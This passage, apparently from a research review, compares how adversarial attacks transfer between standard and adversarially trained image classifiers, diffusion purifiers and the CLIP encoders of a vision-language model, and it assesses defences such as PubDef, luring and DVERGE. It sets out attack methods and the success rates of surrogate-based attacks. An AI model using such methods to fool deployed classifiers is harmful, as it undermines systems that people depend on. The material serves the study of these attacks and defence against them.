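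So two models with different architectures can have similar weaknesses if they were trained in similar ways. If someone later releases a model trained in a new way, attacks built on it could therefore succeed against PubDef much more often than those in the test.

White-box attacks reduce PubDef's accuracy to zero. Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate, perhaps using the hidden model's answers as labels. PubDef therefore protects well against the attacks that take the least effort, and leaves those that take more effort to other safeguards, such as secrecy and query limits.

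### Do robust models share their remaining weaknesses?

Adversarial training makes a hidden model harder to fool, but Wang and colleagues argue that it also makes the model more like other robust models. They argue that an attack that works against one robust defence may therefore work against others.

To compare models, they draw what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. For each number in a picture, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to that number. The map records

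$$\ell = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(G) & \text{if } |G| > 10^{-5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value of +1 means that raising the number would noticeably increase the loss, and −1 means that lowering it would. The similarity of two models is the average cosine similarity of their maps over 100 pictures. For example, the maps (1, 0, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.82.

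The similarity was close to zero whenever either classifier was standard. It was consistently positive between robust classifiers, even across architectures, and their sensitive pixels clustered on the objects in the pictures. But the maps leave out much of what standard models have in common, because OPS transferred very well between standard models at 16/255 even though their maps showed almost no similarity.

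Wang and colleagues then measured transfer with a perturbation budget of 4/255, using 500 pictures that all the models classified correctly. They chose this small budget because larger changes can damage a picture enough to cause errors even in models with nothing in common. The table shows how often the attacks fooled the deployed model.

| Attacked model | Deployed model | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
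| Standard ResNet-50 | Three other standard designs | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Four robust designs | The other three robust designs | 5.8% | 5.9% |

The second and third rows show that sharing an architecture barely helps an attacker when the training differs. Attacks transfer better between robust models than from a standard model to a robust one, as the theory predicts. The highest PGD rate between two robust models was 13.6%, from a Swin transformer to a standard-design vision transformer (ViT). Both robust models came from the same 2022 paper, so their training was probably similar, but their related designs could also explain the result.

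The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for these classifiers. Direct PGD attacks fooled the robust models on 14% to 42% of pictures. On average, attacks made against another robust model were about 18% as successful as direct ones, and the deployed model still classified about 94% of the pictures correctly.

The budget makes a large difference. At 16/255, when the attacker used one robust model to attack another, PGD fooled the target on 37.2% of pictures and OPS fooled it on 48.5%. Awad and colleagues found even stronger transfer between robust convolutional networks at the same budget. The attacks left the targets with 9.0% accuracy, perhaps because all these networks had the same small-budget training.

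Djilani and colleagues also tested attacks at 4/255, and their results support the more moderate view. One strong transfer attack succeeded on 87.4% of pictures against a standard model but only 2.2% against an adversarially trained one. Switching to robust surrogates raised success rates by 6.5 percentage points on average. Against the most robust models, the switch raised the success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with feedback from the target, from 1.3% to 12.6%.

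### Purifiers and image encoders

Wang and colleagues found that an attack made through one purifier can also work against others. Purifiers try to remove a perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. Some blur or compress the picture, while others add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model. They made an attack through one fast diffusion purifier and tested it on eight others. The attack succeeded on between 58.0% and 96.2% of pictures, while PGD that ignored the purifiers averaged about 16%.

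However, every system in this test used the same standard ResNet-50 behind the purifier, and the attacker had its parameters. The attack also fooled that network on 87.6% of pictures without a purifier. Wang and colleagues point out that sharing a classifier is not enough by itself for an attack to transfer, since an attack made through a simple blur succeeded on only 7.4% of pictures against one diffusion purifier. Even so, the experiment shows that changing the purifier does little to protect a known classifier. It doesn't show what would happen if the classifier were hidden, as M is in the luring defence.

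The last test used a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues varied only its image encoder, using the standard CLIP encoder or one of three robust versions. Attacks on the standard encoder fooled the robust ones on at most 0.6% of pictures. Attacks between robust encoders succeeded on 6.0% to 11.8%, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. The two encoders made robust without labels were the most alike, and attacks between them succeeded about 90% as often as direct attacks. The risk to a whole family of defences looks real here, though few attacks succeeded in absolute terms.

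### What if the defender hardens both models?

Suppose a defender uses adversarial training on both the public model and the hidden one. The hidden model will usually be harder to fool than if both were standard. With OPS, the average success rate at 4/255 was 5.9% between robust models and 14.3% between standard ones, and at 16/255 it was 48.5% against 71.9%. (The figures for standard models come from a single surrogate.)

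Making the hidden model robust therefore helps, but making the public one robust too reduces that benefit. A standard public model would be much less useful to an attacker who has no other robust surrogates. In practice, attackers can download robust models from public collections, so withholding another one protects the hidden model only if the withheld model resembles it more closely than those do. A defender who needs a robust public model should at least train it differently from the hidden one.

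The luring defence can't separate the two models in this way, because its public model, the augmented model, contains M. Even so, when Bernhard and colleagues trained M adversarially, attacks designed against the augmented model were much weaker on M than direct attacks. On SVHN, M kept 90% accuracy under attacks designed against the augmented model and 45% under direct attacks. On CIFAR-10, direct attacks cut its accuracy to 41%, less than half of what it kept under the other attacks. Because controls are missing, we can't tell how much of this difference is due to luring.

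Wang and colleagues recommend that future defences aim for "vulnerability diversity" as well as robustness, for example by training models to have different gradients or sensitivity maps. On the feature account, diversity will probably be harder to achieve for robust models than for standard ones, because robust models have to rely on patterns that survive an attack, and there are fewer of these than the fragile patterns available to a standard model. In the theoretical model of Tsipras and colleagues, only one input feature is reliable, so every good robust classifier has to use it.

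The DVERGE results fit this expectation. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised the eight-network ensemble's ordinary accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0%, but lowered its accuracy under white-box attack from 48.9% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues explain that the networks have limited capacity, so learning more of the diverse fragile patterns leaves less capacity for robust ones.
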